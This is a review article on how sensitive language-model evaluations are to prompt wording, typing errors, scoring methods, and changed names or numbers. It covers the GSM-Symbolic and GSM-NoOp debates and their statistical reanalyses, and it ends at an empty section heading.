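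The conditional measure also has a flaw, because a lucky guess counts as solving a question. A model that guesses at random among four options on each of ten wordings has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once.

Sadrieh also calculated how much of the gap between a question's best and worst wording stays hidden when one compares only average scores. Across eleven datasets and four models that Sadrieh had trained further, the hidden share averaged 54 percent. It was 66 percent for the small Qwen model and 41 percent for the large one. So the best wording often varies from question to question. This doesn't prove that particular wordings suit particular questions, because random errors would also produce a high hidden share.

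### Variation that comes from the scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, studied how much of the variation comes from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates that GPT-4o wrote by paraphrasing the original prompts. They scored most answers in two ways.

Conventional scoring uses fixed rules. For multiple-choice questions, a program compares the log-likelihoods (the logarithms of the probabilities) that the tested model assigns to the options and takes the option with the highest value as the model's answer, even if the model would have written something else. For open questions, the program looks for an answer in an expected format and compares it with the correct answer. In the alternative method, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response, and judged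 whether the response matched the correct answer in meaning.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates under the log-likelihood method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90 percent and the standard deviation was half a point.

The scoring method also affected how closely model rankings agreed across templates. A rank correlation of 1 means that the models were in the same order on every template.

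| Benchmark | Models compared | Rank correlation, fixed rules | Rank correlation, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about long stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH program could already recognize different forms of the same expression, so the judge made no difference there. Fixed rules are therefore not a problem if they are flexible enough.

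Hu and Levy found that the probabilities a model assigns usually reveal more of what it has learned than its prompted answers do. The ARC result differs perhaps because a chat model may be about to begin its reply with "The answer is", in which case the probabilities of "A" and "B" as its first word may not mean much. Sadrieh has the opposite worry, that comparing probabilities can hide sensitivity, because the right option may stay slightly ahead while the text the model would write changes completely. Sadrieh's main score instead counts the words that an answer shares with the reference. Hua and colleagues criticize this kind of rigid matching, so some of the variation Sadrieh measured may come from the scoring as well.

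Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their human grading supports a narrower conclusion, that the scoring explains most of the swings in average accuracy, but the template still affected whether many individual questions were answered correctly. Graders marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark in all twelve templates. On 27 percent of the questions, the model was right in some templates and wrong in others, and on GPQA Diamond the figure was 48 percent.

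Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) report less reassuring results in *Brittlebench*. They applied 15 kinds of change to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested eight models. The changes include typing errors, missing minor words, paraphrases, and quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt. A few add a persona or an emotional phrase, so not all are pure rewordings. These are some of the average drops in accuracy, in percentage points, for prompts without solved examples. A minus sign means accuracy rose.

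| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level changes | Characters around the prompt | Paraphrases | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 3.2 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 5.5 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.4% | 3.4 | 3.7 | −0.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8% | 2.0 | 6.4 | −1.1 | 2.1 |

The largest drop from a single kind of change was 12.8 points, for the small Qwen3-4B with line breaks around a prompt that contained solved examples. Romanou and colleagues scored the open models by log-likelihood, whereas the two commercial models answered with a letter. On average, the extra characters didn't lower the commercial models' scores. Some of the open models' losses may therefore have come from the scoring, although the commercial models are also more capable, which could also explain the difference. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results don't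 show how it performs when it works through a question at length.

Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open models in 63 percent of cases. Some of these models were already nearly tied. With solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-4B averaged 55.96 percent and Qwen3-8B averaged 55.97, so a small change in either score could reverse their order.

### Judges that are sensitive to wording

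Using a language model as the judge could make the scoring sensitive to wording too, because the judge also receives a prompt. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, wrote each judge's instructions in five ways and compared the verdicts. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.89 when judges received the same instructions five times, but averaged 0.40 across models and tasks when the instructions were reworded. Human annotators who received the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

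Some rewordings were not quite equivalent. One prompt asked whether a response was "understandable", and its paraphrase asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably a higher standard. People apparently treated such differences as unimportant more often than the models did.

The effect depended on the task, with kappa averaging 0.28 for open-ended ratings, 0.47 for correctness and 0.69 for whether an answer followed from the evidence provided. Even the correctness judges graded from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for disagreement than the right-or-wrong decision Hua and colleagues asked for. An erratic judge would also usually add variation between templates, and Hua and colleagues found very little. When they replaced Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the results on ARC-Challenge barely changed for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini. Its score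 had a standard deviation of 2 points when it judged itself and half a point when GPT-4o-mini judged it, so the judge accounted for most of the variation in that score.

### Screening paraphrases for equal meaning

A rewording that accidentally changes the meaning can make a model look unreliable even though it answered the new question correctly. Researchers now usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and these models make mistakes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested models that watch a robot and score its progress towards a goal. At least one of two human annotators objected to 25 of 210 machine-written paraphrases of the goals, or 12 percent.

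Their filter used three language models to compare each paraphrase with the original and discarded it if any of the three flagged a difference, even an added word such as "slowly". It discarded 24 of the 25 faulty paraphrases, along with 17 that people had accepted. Faghih and colleagues removed paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, used a language model to check whether both versions requested exactly the same information, and used a second program to test whether each version implied the other. Human annotators then judged 92 to 98 percent of the surviving pairs equivalent, depending on the dataset.

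Sadrieh screened templates by hand and found a different kind of fault. In one template, the model had to name the type of information requested by the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?", and the correct answer was "other location". The template didn't list the categories, so no model could know to give that answer, and a low score would not show sensitivity to wording.

With strict screening, average accuracy stayed fairly stable in Faghih and colleagues' study, usually moving by no more than 5 points and never by more than 7.3. Individual answers were much less stable. On up to 23 percent of the questions, depending on the model and dataset, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across all the wordings. On up to 47 percent, at least two wordings received different grades.

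The last figure is sensitive to the few faulty paraphrases that remain, because a single one can make a whole set look unstable. If 5 percent of paraphrases were faulty and each set had five paraphrases, about 23 percent of sets would contain at least one faulty paraphrase. Not every fault changes the answer, and Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks left their conclusions unchanged.

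Still, their results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, suggest a common cause. Average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points below accuracy on the original for all 13 models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-4.1. If the models were simply misreading harmless rewordings, the stronger ones would probably lose much less. Paraphrases that had lost a detail would produce a gap for all the models, and so would training data that contained the original problems.

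Contradictions remained after screening in Jeung and colleagues' robot test. When the paraphrases used synonyms, GPT-5.1 judged the same robot behaviour a failure under one wording and a success under another for 15 percent of the recordings. This rose to 30 percent when the paraphrases described the desired end state instead of the action, or the reverse.

### Typing errors

People can usually read "porblem" without difficulty, but a misspelling can change how a tokenizer splits the word. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered questions from four benchmarks by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard, swapping adjacent letters, or inserting fillers such as "um". With errors in 10 percent of the words, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5 percent to 70.6 percent with replaced letters and 56.9 percent with swapped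 letters. With fillers, it was 84.0 percent.

Zhu and colleagues argue that misspelled words break into unusual fragments, which draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. Across 4,160 examples, a correct answer was more likely to become wrong when the errors broke up more tokens, even after controlling for prompt length. A smaller experiment with Llama-3.1-8B gave weaker support. The model scored 64.2 percent with typos from wrong keys and 66.2 percent with harmless extra words that made the prompt equally long. Swapped letters broke up just as many tokens as wrong keys, but the model scored 68.2 percent with them.

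A simpler explanation for the large drops on GSM8K may be that some edits changed the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues found that damaged numbers caused most of the failures on that test. Swapping the digits of 12, for example, gives 21, which makes a different problem with a different answer. If the program altered digits as well as letters, part of the drop comes from edits like this, and a model that solved the altered problem correctly would have been marked wrong. Romanou and colleagues avoided this by protecting equations and mathematical expressions from typing errors. In their study, typing errors reduced accuracy by 4.3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5.

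### Larger models and explicit reasoning

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models are less sensitive to wording, and whether models that write out their reasoning are less sensitive still.

| Study | Change | Larger models | Explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Format | Spread remains | No comparison |
| Faghih and colleagues | Screened paraphrases | Fewer changed answers | Fewer changed answers |
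| Romanou and colleagues | Mainly word-level changes | Mixed results | Drop falls from 2.8 to 2.4 points (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Wrong keys | Smaller drops at 70 billion parameters | Drop grows from 9.3 to 14.7 points (GPT-5.4) |
| Jeung and colleagues | Paraphrased robot goals | No reliable improvement | No reliable improvement |

The clearest evidence that larger models are less sensitive to prompts comes from Faghih and colleagues' tests of six Qwen3 models. On GSM8K, the share of questions with conflicting grades fell steadily from 48 percent for the smallest model to 16 percent for the largest. But the larger models also solved more of the problems, and a model that is nearly always right can have few conflicting grades. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a question in any given wording, the expected variance of its score is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at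 *p* = 0.5 and less than 0.05 at *p* = 0.95. Some of the drop in conflicting grades may therefore be due to higher accuracy.

Larger models were not consistently steadier under other changes. In Romanou and colleagues' study, the drop from word-level changes was smaller in Llama 3.1 70B than in the 8B version, but larger in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-4B. In the robot test, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave contradictory answers more often than the 32-billion-parameter version. Jeung and colleagues also tested two small models from earlier work, which were steadier than nearly all the general-purpose ones, probably because their developers had trained them specifically to score robots.

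Reasoning might help with paraphrases but not with typing errors because a paraphrase keeps all the information, while a typing error may make a number impossible to recover. This would explain why GPT-5.4's thinking mode did not help, but not why it made the losses worse. On clean text, the model scored about the same with thinking on (90.5 percent) and off (90.8 percent). Romanou and colleagues found that their changes also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, so an early misreading may cause errors in later steps. No study in the table compares paraphrases and typing errors on the same model with reasoning on and off, which would be the most direct test.

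### Reliability and reasoning

People usually ask a model a question once, in their own words, so changes in individual answers matter more to them than the stable average. GPT-4.1 solved 94 percent of the GSM8K problems in their original wording, but on 15 percent of the problems it was right in some wordings and wrong in others. A user can't tell from a single answer whether their question is one of these. Developers who use models to score other systems face the same problem. When Jeung and colleagues had models choose the best of several robot attempts, models that more often gave contradictory answers made worse choices, even when their average error was similar.

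Such instability is weak evidence about reasoning, partly because it also appears on questions that require little reasoning, such as recalling a date or a name. GPT-4.1 received conflicting grades on 30 percent of the factual questions in SimpleQA, twice its rate on GSM8K, but on only 8 percent of the competition problems in MATH-500. The model was also less accurate on the factual questions, which probably explains much of the difference. Uncertainty about an answer can therefore produce the same instability as a failure to reason.

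The changes also go in both directions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B's grade for the original wording differed from its most common grade across wordings on 23 percent of the questions. Its accuracy was 16.9 percent by either count because it gained as many correct answers as it lost. Jiang and colleagues' test compares those two accuracies, so *z* would be zero and the model would meet their standard for a genuine reasoner, even though it got about five out of six questions wrong.

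Even a consistent drop in accuracy after rewording would not show where the model failed, because a misspelled word or an unfamiliar phrase can cause a mistake before the model starts to solve the problem.

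## Tests that change names and numbers

Tests that insert new names and numbers avoid the problem of faulty paraphrases, because a program can calculate the new answer with the same formula. The leading example is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released in October 2024. Many people took it as evidence that language models can't really reason. In two later analyses, researchers dispute how much of the effect it reported is real and what causes it.

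### The GSM-Symbolic results

The GSM8K test set contains 1,319 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. Mirzadeh and colleagues picked 100 of them at random and turned each into a template. In one original problem, a boy has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and a tube of bouncy balls, for a total of 62 toys. The tube holds 62 − 31 − 8 − 9 = 14 balls. One variant has 71 blocks, 47 animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in total, so the answer is 90.

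The researchers generated 50 variants from each template and divided the 5,000 problems into 50 sets of 100, each containing one variant of every original. They checked ten variants per template by hand, along with any question that fewer than two models had solved. The 25 models were 21 open ones with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Each prompt began with eight examples with step-by-step solutions.

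Accuracy varied between sets even though every set required the same steps. The best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points for Google's Gemma-2-9B and by about 15 for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. Of the 25 models, 22 also had lower average accuracy on the variants than on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, solved 88 of the 100 originals but averaged 82.1 percent on the variants.

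When only names, places, foods and currencies changed, the scores still varied, but a model's score on the original questions was usually near the middle of the range. Changing only the numbers lowered the average and widened the range, and changing the numbers along with these details lowered the average further. Mirzadeh and colleagues mentioned contamination (test questions or answers in the training data) and a lack of genuine reasoning as possible explanations for the drop.

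### Variation expected by chance

In a post for a machine-learning conference's blog, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, argued that the variation between sets is not surprising. Suppose a model solves each problem with probability *p*, independently of the others. The number of correct answers in a set of *N* problems then follows a binomial distribution, with

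variance = *N p* (1 − *p*).

For Phi-3.5-mini, *p* is about 0.821, so the variance is 100 × 0.821 × 0.179 = 14.7 and the standard deviation is 3.8 points. The highest and lowest of 50 such scores would typically be about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 17 points, slightly more than the observed 15.

| Model | Score on the 100 originals | Average on the variants | Observed standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation |
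|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 | 2.3 |

The observed scores vary less than the formula predicts. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that this is because some templates are harder than others. If *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability of solving template *t* and *p̄* is the average over all templates, the variance is

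Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p<sub>t</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>t</sub>*) = *N p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Σ<sub>*t*</sub> (*p<sub>t</sub>* − *p̄*)².

The last term is larger when the templates differ more in difficulty. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 80 of the templates and never solves the other 20 would score exactly 80 percent on every set.

In the final version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that this extreme case is how a true reasoner should behave. A student who knows grade-school but not high-school mathematics will score 50 percent on an evenly mixed test, and not by chance. If only the names change, they expect a reasoner to solve every variant of a problem if it solved the original and none if it failed. Gemma-2-9B did not fit this pattern. They accept that people sometimes slip but believe such slips are very rare on problems this simple.

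The first half of this expectation depends on how often people slip, which the researchers did not measure. The second half is doubtful, because someone who failed the original through a slip would probably solve the next variant. Slips, including the arithmetic and copying mistakes that Ivanova and colleagues mention, could produce the variation as easily as pattern matching could.

The binomial formula also explains why scores varied more as accuracy fell when Mirzadeh and colleagues made the problems harder by adding clauses that required more calculation. In the formula, *p*(1 − *p*) is largest at *p* = 0.5, so variation increases whenever accuracy falls from a high level towards one half. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead took the greater variation as a sign that matching patterns had become harder. For a model already below one half, the formula predicts that variation will shrink as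 accuracy falls. This happened with the small Gemma-2B, whose accuracy fell from 24.5 percent on the easiest version to 1.5 percent on the hardest, while its standard deviation shrank from 3.9 points to 1.6.

### Whether the drop could be chance

A model's score on the originals is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 questions. For 88 correct answers out of 100, the 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for a proportion, is about 80 to 93 percent. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1 percent on the variants, which is within that range.

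Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare each model's two scores. The test calculates how probable a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the true success rates were equal. At the 5 percent level, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better.

Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample *t*-test, which compares the average of the 50 variant scores with the original score and treats the original score as a fixed number. By this test, the drop was significant for most models. For example, Phi-3.5-mini's average has a standard error of 3.38/√50, or about 0.48 points, so its drop of 5.9 points is about 12 standard errors.

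However, this test accounts for chance variation in scores on the variants but not on the originals. A variant set whose score is one standard deviation from the average is about seven standard errors from it. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, more than three quarters of the variant sets would differ significantly from the rest on this test, even though the same program generated them all. A significant result therefore doesn't show that the originals are special. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, and leave readers to choose between the two sets of assumptions.

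A drop too small to detect in a single model can still be real. Ivanova and colleagues looked for a general trend with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares pairs of scores across models. Versions of the same model tend to succeed and fail together, so they used one model from each of seven families. The two-sided *p*-value was 0.047 with the largest model from each family and 0.078 with the smallest. They describe this as weak evidence of a general decline. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so a decline could also mean that the originals were slightly easier than the variants.

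### The effect of larger numbers

One template gives reason to suspect that the originals were easier. Mirzadeh and colleagues printed the template for the bouncy-ball problem as an illustration, and Ivanova and colleagues later proposed narrower ranges for its numbers.

| Quantity | Original value | Range in the template | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 4–40 |
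| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 4–40 |
| All toys | 62 | 100–500 | 10–100 |

The template could not have generated the original problem, because the smallest total the template allows is 100 toys. This template may be unusual, since Mirzadeh and colleagues report checking that each problem's original values satisfied its template's conditions.

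To estimate what the larger numbers might cost, Ivanova and colleagues tested two models on plain addition questions such as "What is 147 + 562?" For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated the probability *p* of a correct sum as

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 3.95 − 0.257*D* − 0.023*C*,

where *D* is the total number of digits in the two numbers and *C* is the number of times the sum requires carrying. Without carrying, this gives 95 percent for a pair of two-digit numbers and 92 percent for a pair of three-digit numbers.

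The bouncy-ball problem takes three operations. If subtraction is as hard as addition, the probability that Phi-3.5-mini gets all three right is 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920, or 82.1 percent, with the template's ranges and 0.955 × 0.954 × 0.950, or 86.6 percent, with the smaller ranges. So even if the model always chose the right operations, the larger numbers alone would lower its accuracy on this problem by 4.5 points. Its observed drop across all the problems was 5.9 points.

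The two figures are close, but the first is an estimate for one template out of 100. That estimate also depends heavily on the model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the same calculation gives a loss of only 0.8 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues considered this explanation and thought it unlikely to account for much of the drop. They extracted the equations from solutions written by the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B and found that 98.9 percent were correct on GSM8K and 98.3 percent on the variants. At those rates, the chance of completing four calculations without an arithmetic error would be 95.7 percent on GSM8K (0.989⁴) and 93.4 percent on the variants (0.983⁴). That is a difference of 2.3 points, compared with the model's reported drop of 7.9, so arithmetic mistakes probably explain only part of the drop, at least for this model.

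### A reanalysis that accounts for templates

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 21 open models, which gave them a result for every individual question. This let them use a mixed-effects model:

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub>*V* + *u<sub>t</sub>*.

Here *P* is the probability of a correct answer, and *V* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant. The random intercept *u<sub>t</sub>* gives each template its own level of difficulty. Without it, the analysis would treat 50 variants of one hard problem as 50 independent pieces of evidence. The odds ratio exp(*β*<sub>1</sub>) measures the effect of switching from an original to a variant. A ratio of 1 means no change, and 0.5 means the odds of a correct answer are half as high for a variant as for the original from the same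 template.

To calculate *p*-values, Długosz and colleagues drew 2,000 random samples of the templates and refitted their statistical model to each. The change was significant at the 5 percent level for 8 of the 20 language models. They had first fitted the statistical model only once for each language model, which gave two additional significant results, but one of those fits was faulty.

With 20 tests at the 5 percent level, at least one false positive is likely even if nothing has changed. The Holm–Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. Phi-3.5-mini had the second-smallest *p*-value, 0.013, which the correction raised to 0.25. Only the result for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, remained significant.

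| Model | Originals | Variants | *p* | Corrected *p* | Odds ratio | Odds ratio after controlling for large numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.013 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69% | 61.1% | 0.024 | 0.432 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.025 | 0.432 | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |
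| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.026 | 0.432 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-2B | 19% | 12.0% | 0.030 | 0.443 | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.042 | 0.588 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.043 | 0.588 | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |

Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 points, so these counts don't show that most models were unaffected. Many of the estimates are also very uncertain. Phi-3-medium's 2.8-point drop in accuracy was not significant, but the 95 percent interval for its odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, so the true effect could be anything from a large loss to a modest gain. More variants would not narrow this interval much, because each template has only one original.

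The rerun also casts doubt on two of the four significant results that Ivanova and colleagues found in the published scores. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' table, Gemma-7B and its instruction-tuned version have the same average on the variants (25.6 percent) and the same standard deviation, although they scored 50 and 33 percent on the originals. The two versions of Llama-3-8B also have identical results on the variants. Someone probably entered one model's results for both models in each pair. In the rerun, Gemma-7B dropped by 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama-3-8B dropped by 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6. The other two, for Phi-2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, were again significant in the rerun before correction.

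Długosz and colleagues also checked whether the bouncy-ball template was an exception. They extracted the whole numbers from all the original questions and variants and compared the two distributions with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was 0.12 (*p* < 0.001), and the variants tended to have larger numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly", but they had counted digits in the answers, not the questions.

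To control for this shift, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question and included the total in their statistical model. The total is 5.1 for the original bouncy-ball problem and 7.4 for the variant with 238 toys. With this control, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. But a drop can lose significance even if its estimated size barely changes. Gemma-2B's odds ratio only rose from 0.42 to 0.49, so large numbers explain little of its drop. They explain more of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, since its ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59.

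### Different reasons for failure

A wrong answer can combine several kinds of mistake. When Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 received the problem with 238 toys, it calculated 71 + 47 + 30 as 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158 to get −80 and concluded that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic slip, but subtracting in the wrong order suggests that the model also failed to track what the numbers stood for.

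To separate such causes, Długosz and colleagues gave the eight affected models four new prompts. Two reworded the solved examples, and one of these also listed the known quantities and the quantity to find. In the other two, the researchers asked for a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model didn't have to do the arithmetic.

The clearest result came from Phi-2, whose accuracy with the original prompt fell from 60 percent on the original problems to 39.7 percent on the variants. When it wrote simple programs instead, it solved 63 percent of the originals and 66.6 percent of the variants. It could evidently identify the right operations for the variants as well as for the originals, and Długosz and colleagues conclude that its main weakness is arithmetic. Phi-2's drop was the only one that remained significant after correction, and it is probably not a failure of reasoning,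 if reasoning means working out which steps to take.

Their explanations for the other models are less certain. Llama-3-8B left many answers blank when it received the reworded examples, and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55 to 21 percent with one prompt and to 16 percent with the other. They suggest that it could not follow an unfamiliar format and solve the problem at the same time. For Gemma-2B, the gap disappeared when the examples listed the quantities, from which they infer that the model had trouble remembering which number belonged to which object. But the gap closed mostly because accuracy on the originals fell from 19 to 12 percent, while accuracy on the variants rose only from 12.0 to 14.5 percent.

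The evidence for pattern matching is strongest for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B. Their scores dropped significantly only with the original prompt, and controlling for large numbers made almost no difference. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than that the two models were reproducing patterns from their training data.

This is a conclusion by elimination, and Gemma-2-9B's scores don't fit it very well. If the familiar prompt had helped the model recall the originals, an unfamiliar prompt should have lowered its score on them. With the listed quantities, its score instead rose from 69 to 72 percent on the originals and from 61.1 to 71.2 percent on the variants. The model could apparently solve many of the variants it had failed under the standard prompt. Mathstral's scores fit better, since the same change lowered them from 82 to 78 percent on the originals and raised them from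 75.1 to 77.7 percent on the variants. Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to format could also explain such results.

### Contamination

GSM8K is public and very widely used, so some of its questions and answers have probably ended up in training data. Suppose that a model can solve a share *a* of problems of this kind without having seen them, and that it has memorized the answers to a random share *c* of the originals. Its expected scores are then

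originals: *a* + *c*(1 − *a*),  variants: *a*.

If a model can solve a fraction *a* of such problems and has memorized a fraction *c* of the originals, its score drops by *c*(1 − *a*) on the variants. A model that can solve 80 percent and has memorized 30 percent would score 86 percent on the originals and 80 percent on the variants. This 6-point drop is about the same as Phi-3.5-mini's.

In this example, the drop shows that the original score was too high. The model recalled some answers, which is pattern matching in the plainest sense, but the drop doesn't show how it solved 80 percent of the variants. It might have worked out the steps or relied on more general patterns that also cover new numbers.

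Memorization could explain why changing the numbers in a problem lowers accuracy more than changing the names. A model that has memorized "14" for the bouncy-ball problem will still be right if only the boy's name changes, but wrong if the numbers change. However, harder arithmetic could also cause this difference. Researchers could separate the two effects by using new numbers no larger than the originals, which would remove most of the arithmetic effect but leave any effect of memorization. They could also count how often a model gives the original answer after the numbers change, since an arithmetic mistake would seldom produce exactly that number.

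Contamination can also hide a weakness. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates and the 5,000 variants, so a newer model could score equally well on the originals and the variants because it has trained on both.

### Larger and newer models

The rerun used models from 2023 and 2024, none with more than 27 billion parameters. Długosz and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to the most capable models. Even in the original study, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by only 0.1 points and o1-mini's rose by 1.5, although o1-preview's fell by 3.3. The claim that new numbers lower performance was therefore weak for some of the strongest models of 2024.

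Results for newer models are harder to interpret. Replicate's *granite 4.0 h small*, a copy of an IBM model card, lists scores for four models. Three scored 3.6 to 5.6 points lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. The fourth, which had the highest GSM8K score, got 87.3 percent on GSM8K and 87.4 percent on GSM-Symbolic. If the GSM8K scores cover the full test set, these results don't compare each variant with its original question.

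*Olmo Hybrid* reports a much larger gap for Qwen 3 8B, an open model from Alibaba.

*Olmo Hybrid* (2026) reports that its base model scores 84.2 percent on GSM8K and 65.4 percent on GSM-Symbolic. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes the same set of tests, lists three subsets under GSM-Symbolic. If two of them are the harder versions with extra clauses, much of the 19-point gap comes from longer problems rather than new names and numbers.

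Other recent tests made different changes. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) reworded and reformatted the same 100 problems but kept the numbers the same. It found that stronger models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, coped well. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a March 2026 rerun that included Claude Opus 4.6, tested the effect of adding irrelevant information.

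 The rerun in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore doesn't isolate the effect of new numbers.

Random variants may also miss a model's worst failures. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched the GSM-Symbolic templates for names and numbers that a given model finds especially hard. Their program replaced one name or number at a time and measured how much the model's internal activity differed from its activity on variants it had solved. It kept the variants with the largest differences and repeated the process.

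| Model | Drop on random variants | Drop on variants from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 9.7 points | 17.6 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 2.2 points | 9.0 points |

These models are also from 2024, but Qwen-2.5-72B is much larger than any in the rerun. Its small drop on random variants didn't mean that it could handle every variant. The larger, 9-point drop doesn't measure how often the model fails on ordinary variants, because the search selects variants using the model's own responses, and any solver that sometimes slips would do worse on problems selected this way. The drop also doesn't explain why the model fails, and Mondorf and colleagues found that many of the moderately difficult variants led to minor arithmetic errors.

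They also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct solutions to variants it had failed, then tested it on templates absent from this training. Training on the hardest third of the failed variants raised its accuracy from 69.3 to 83.0 percent, while training on the easiest third raised it to only 72.9 percent. Many of the model's failures therefore did not come from a fixed limit on what it could learn, and the improvement carried over to problems with different solution steps.

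## Tests that add irrelevant information or change the answer

A problem with new names and numbers still contains only the facts needed to solve it, while everyday questions often contain much more. Mirzadeh and colleagues also built GSM-NoOp to test whether models could ignore what they didn't need. They took their templates and added a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer, like the one about Oliver's smaller kiwis.

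### GSM-NoOp

Every model tested did worse on GSM-NoOp, which adds an irrelevant statement to each problem. GPT-4o averaged 94.9 percent on the ordinary variants and 63.0 percent on GSM-NoOp. The small Phi-3-mini had the largest drop, over 65 percent. The score of o1-preview, which reasons at length before answering, also dropped significantly. The models tended to turn the added statement into an operation. For example, they subtracted fruit described as smaller, and they often multiplied when a statement mentioned a discount, whatever the context. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the problems in the training data contained only necessary information, so the models had learned to use all of it.

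They then tried to help the models by changing the eight solved examples at the start of the prompt. In one version, all eight were variants of the question the model had to answer, without the added statement, so the prompt showed the right steps eight times. Some weaker models improved a lot, but others, including some that did better on the ordinary problems, hardly changed. In another version, the examples came from different GSM-NoOp problems, and each solution ignored the irrelevant statement. Llama-3-8B's score stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly.

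### The 2026 rerun

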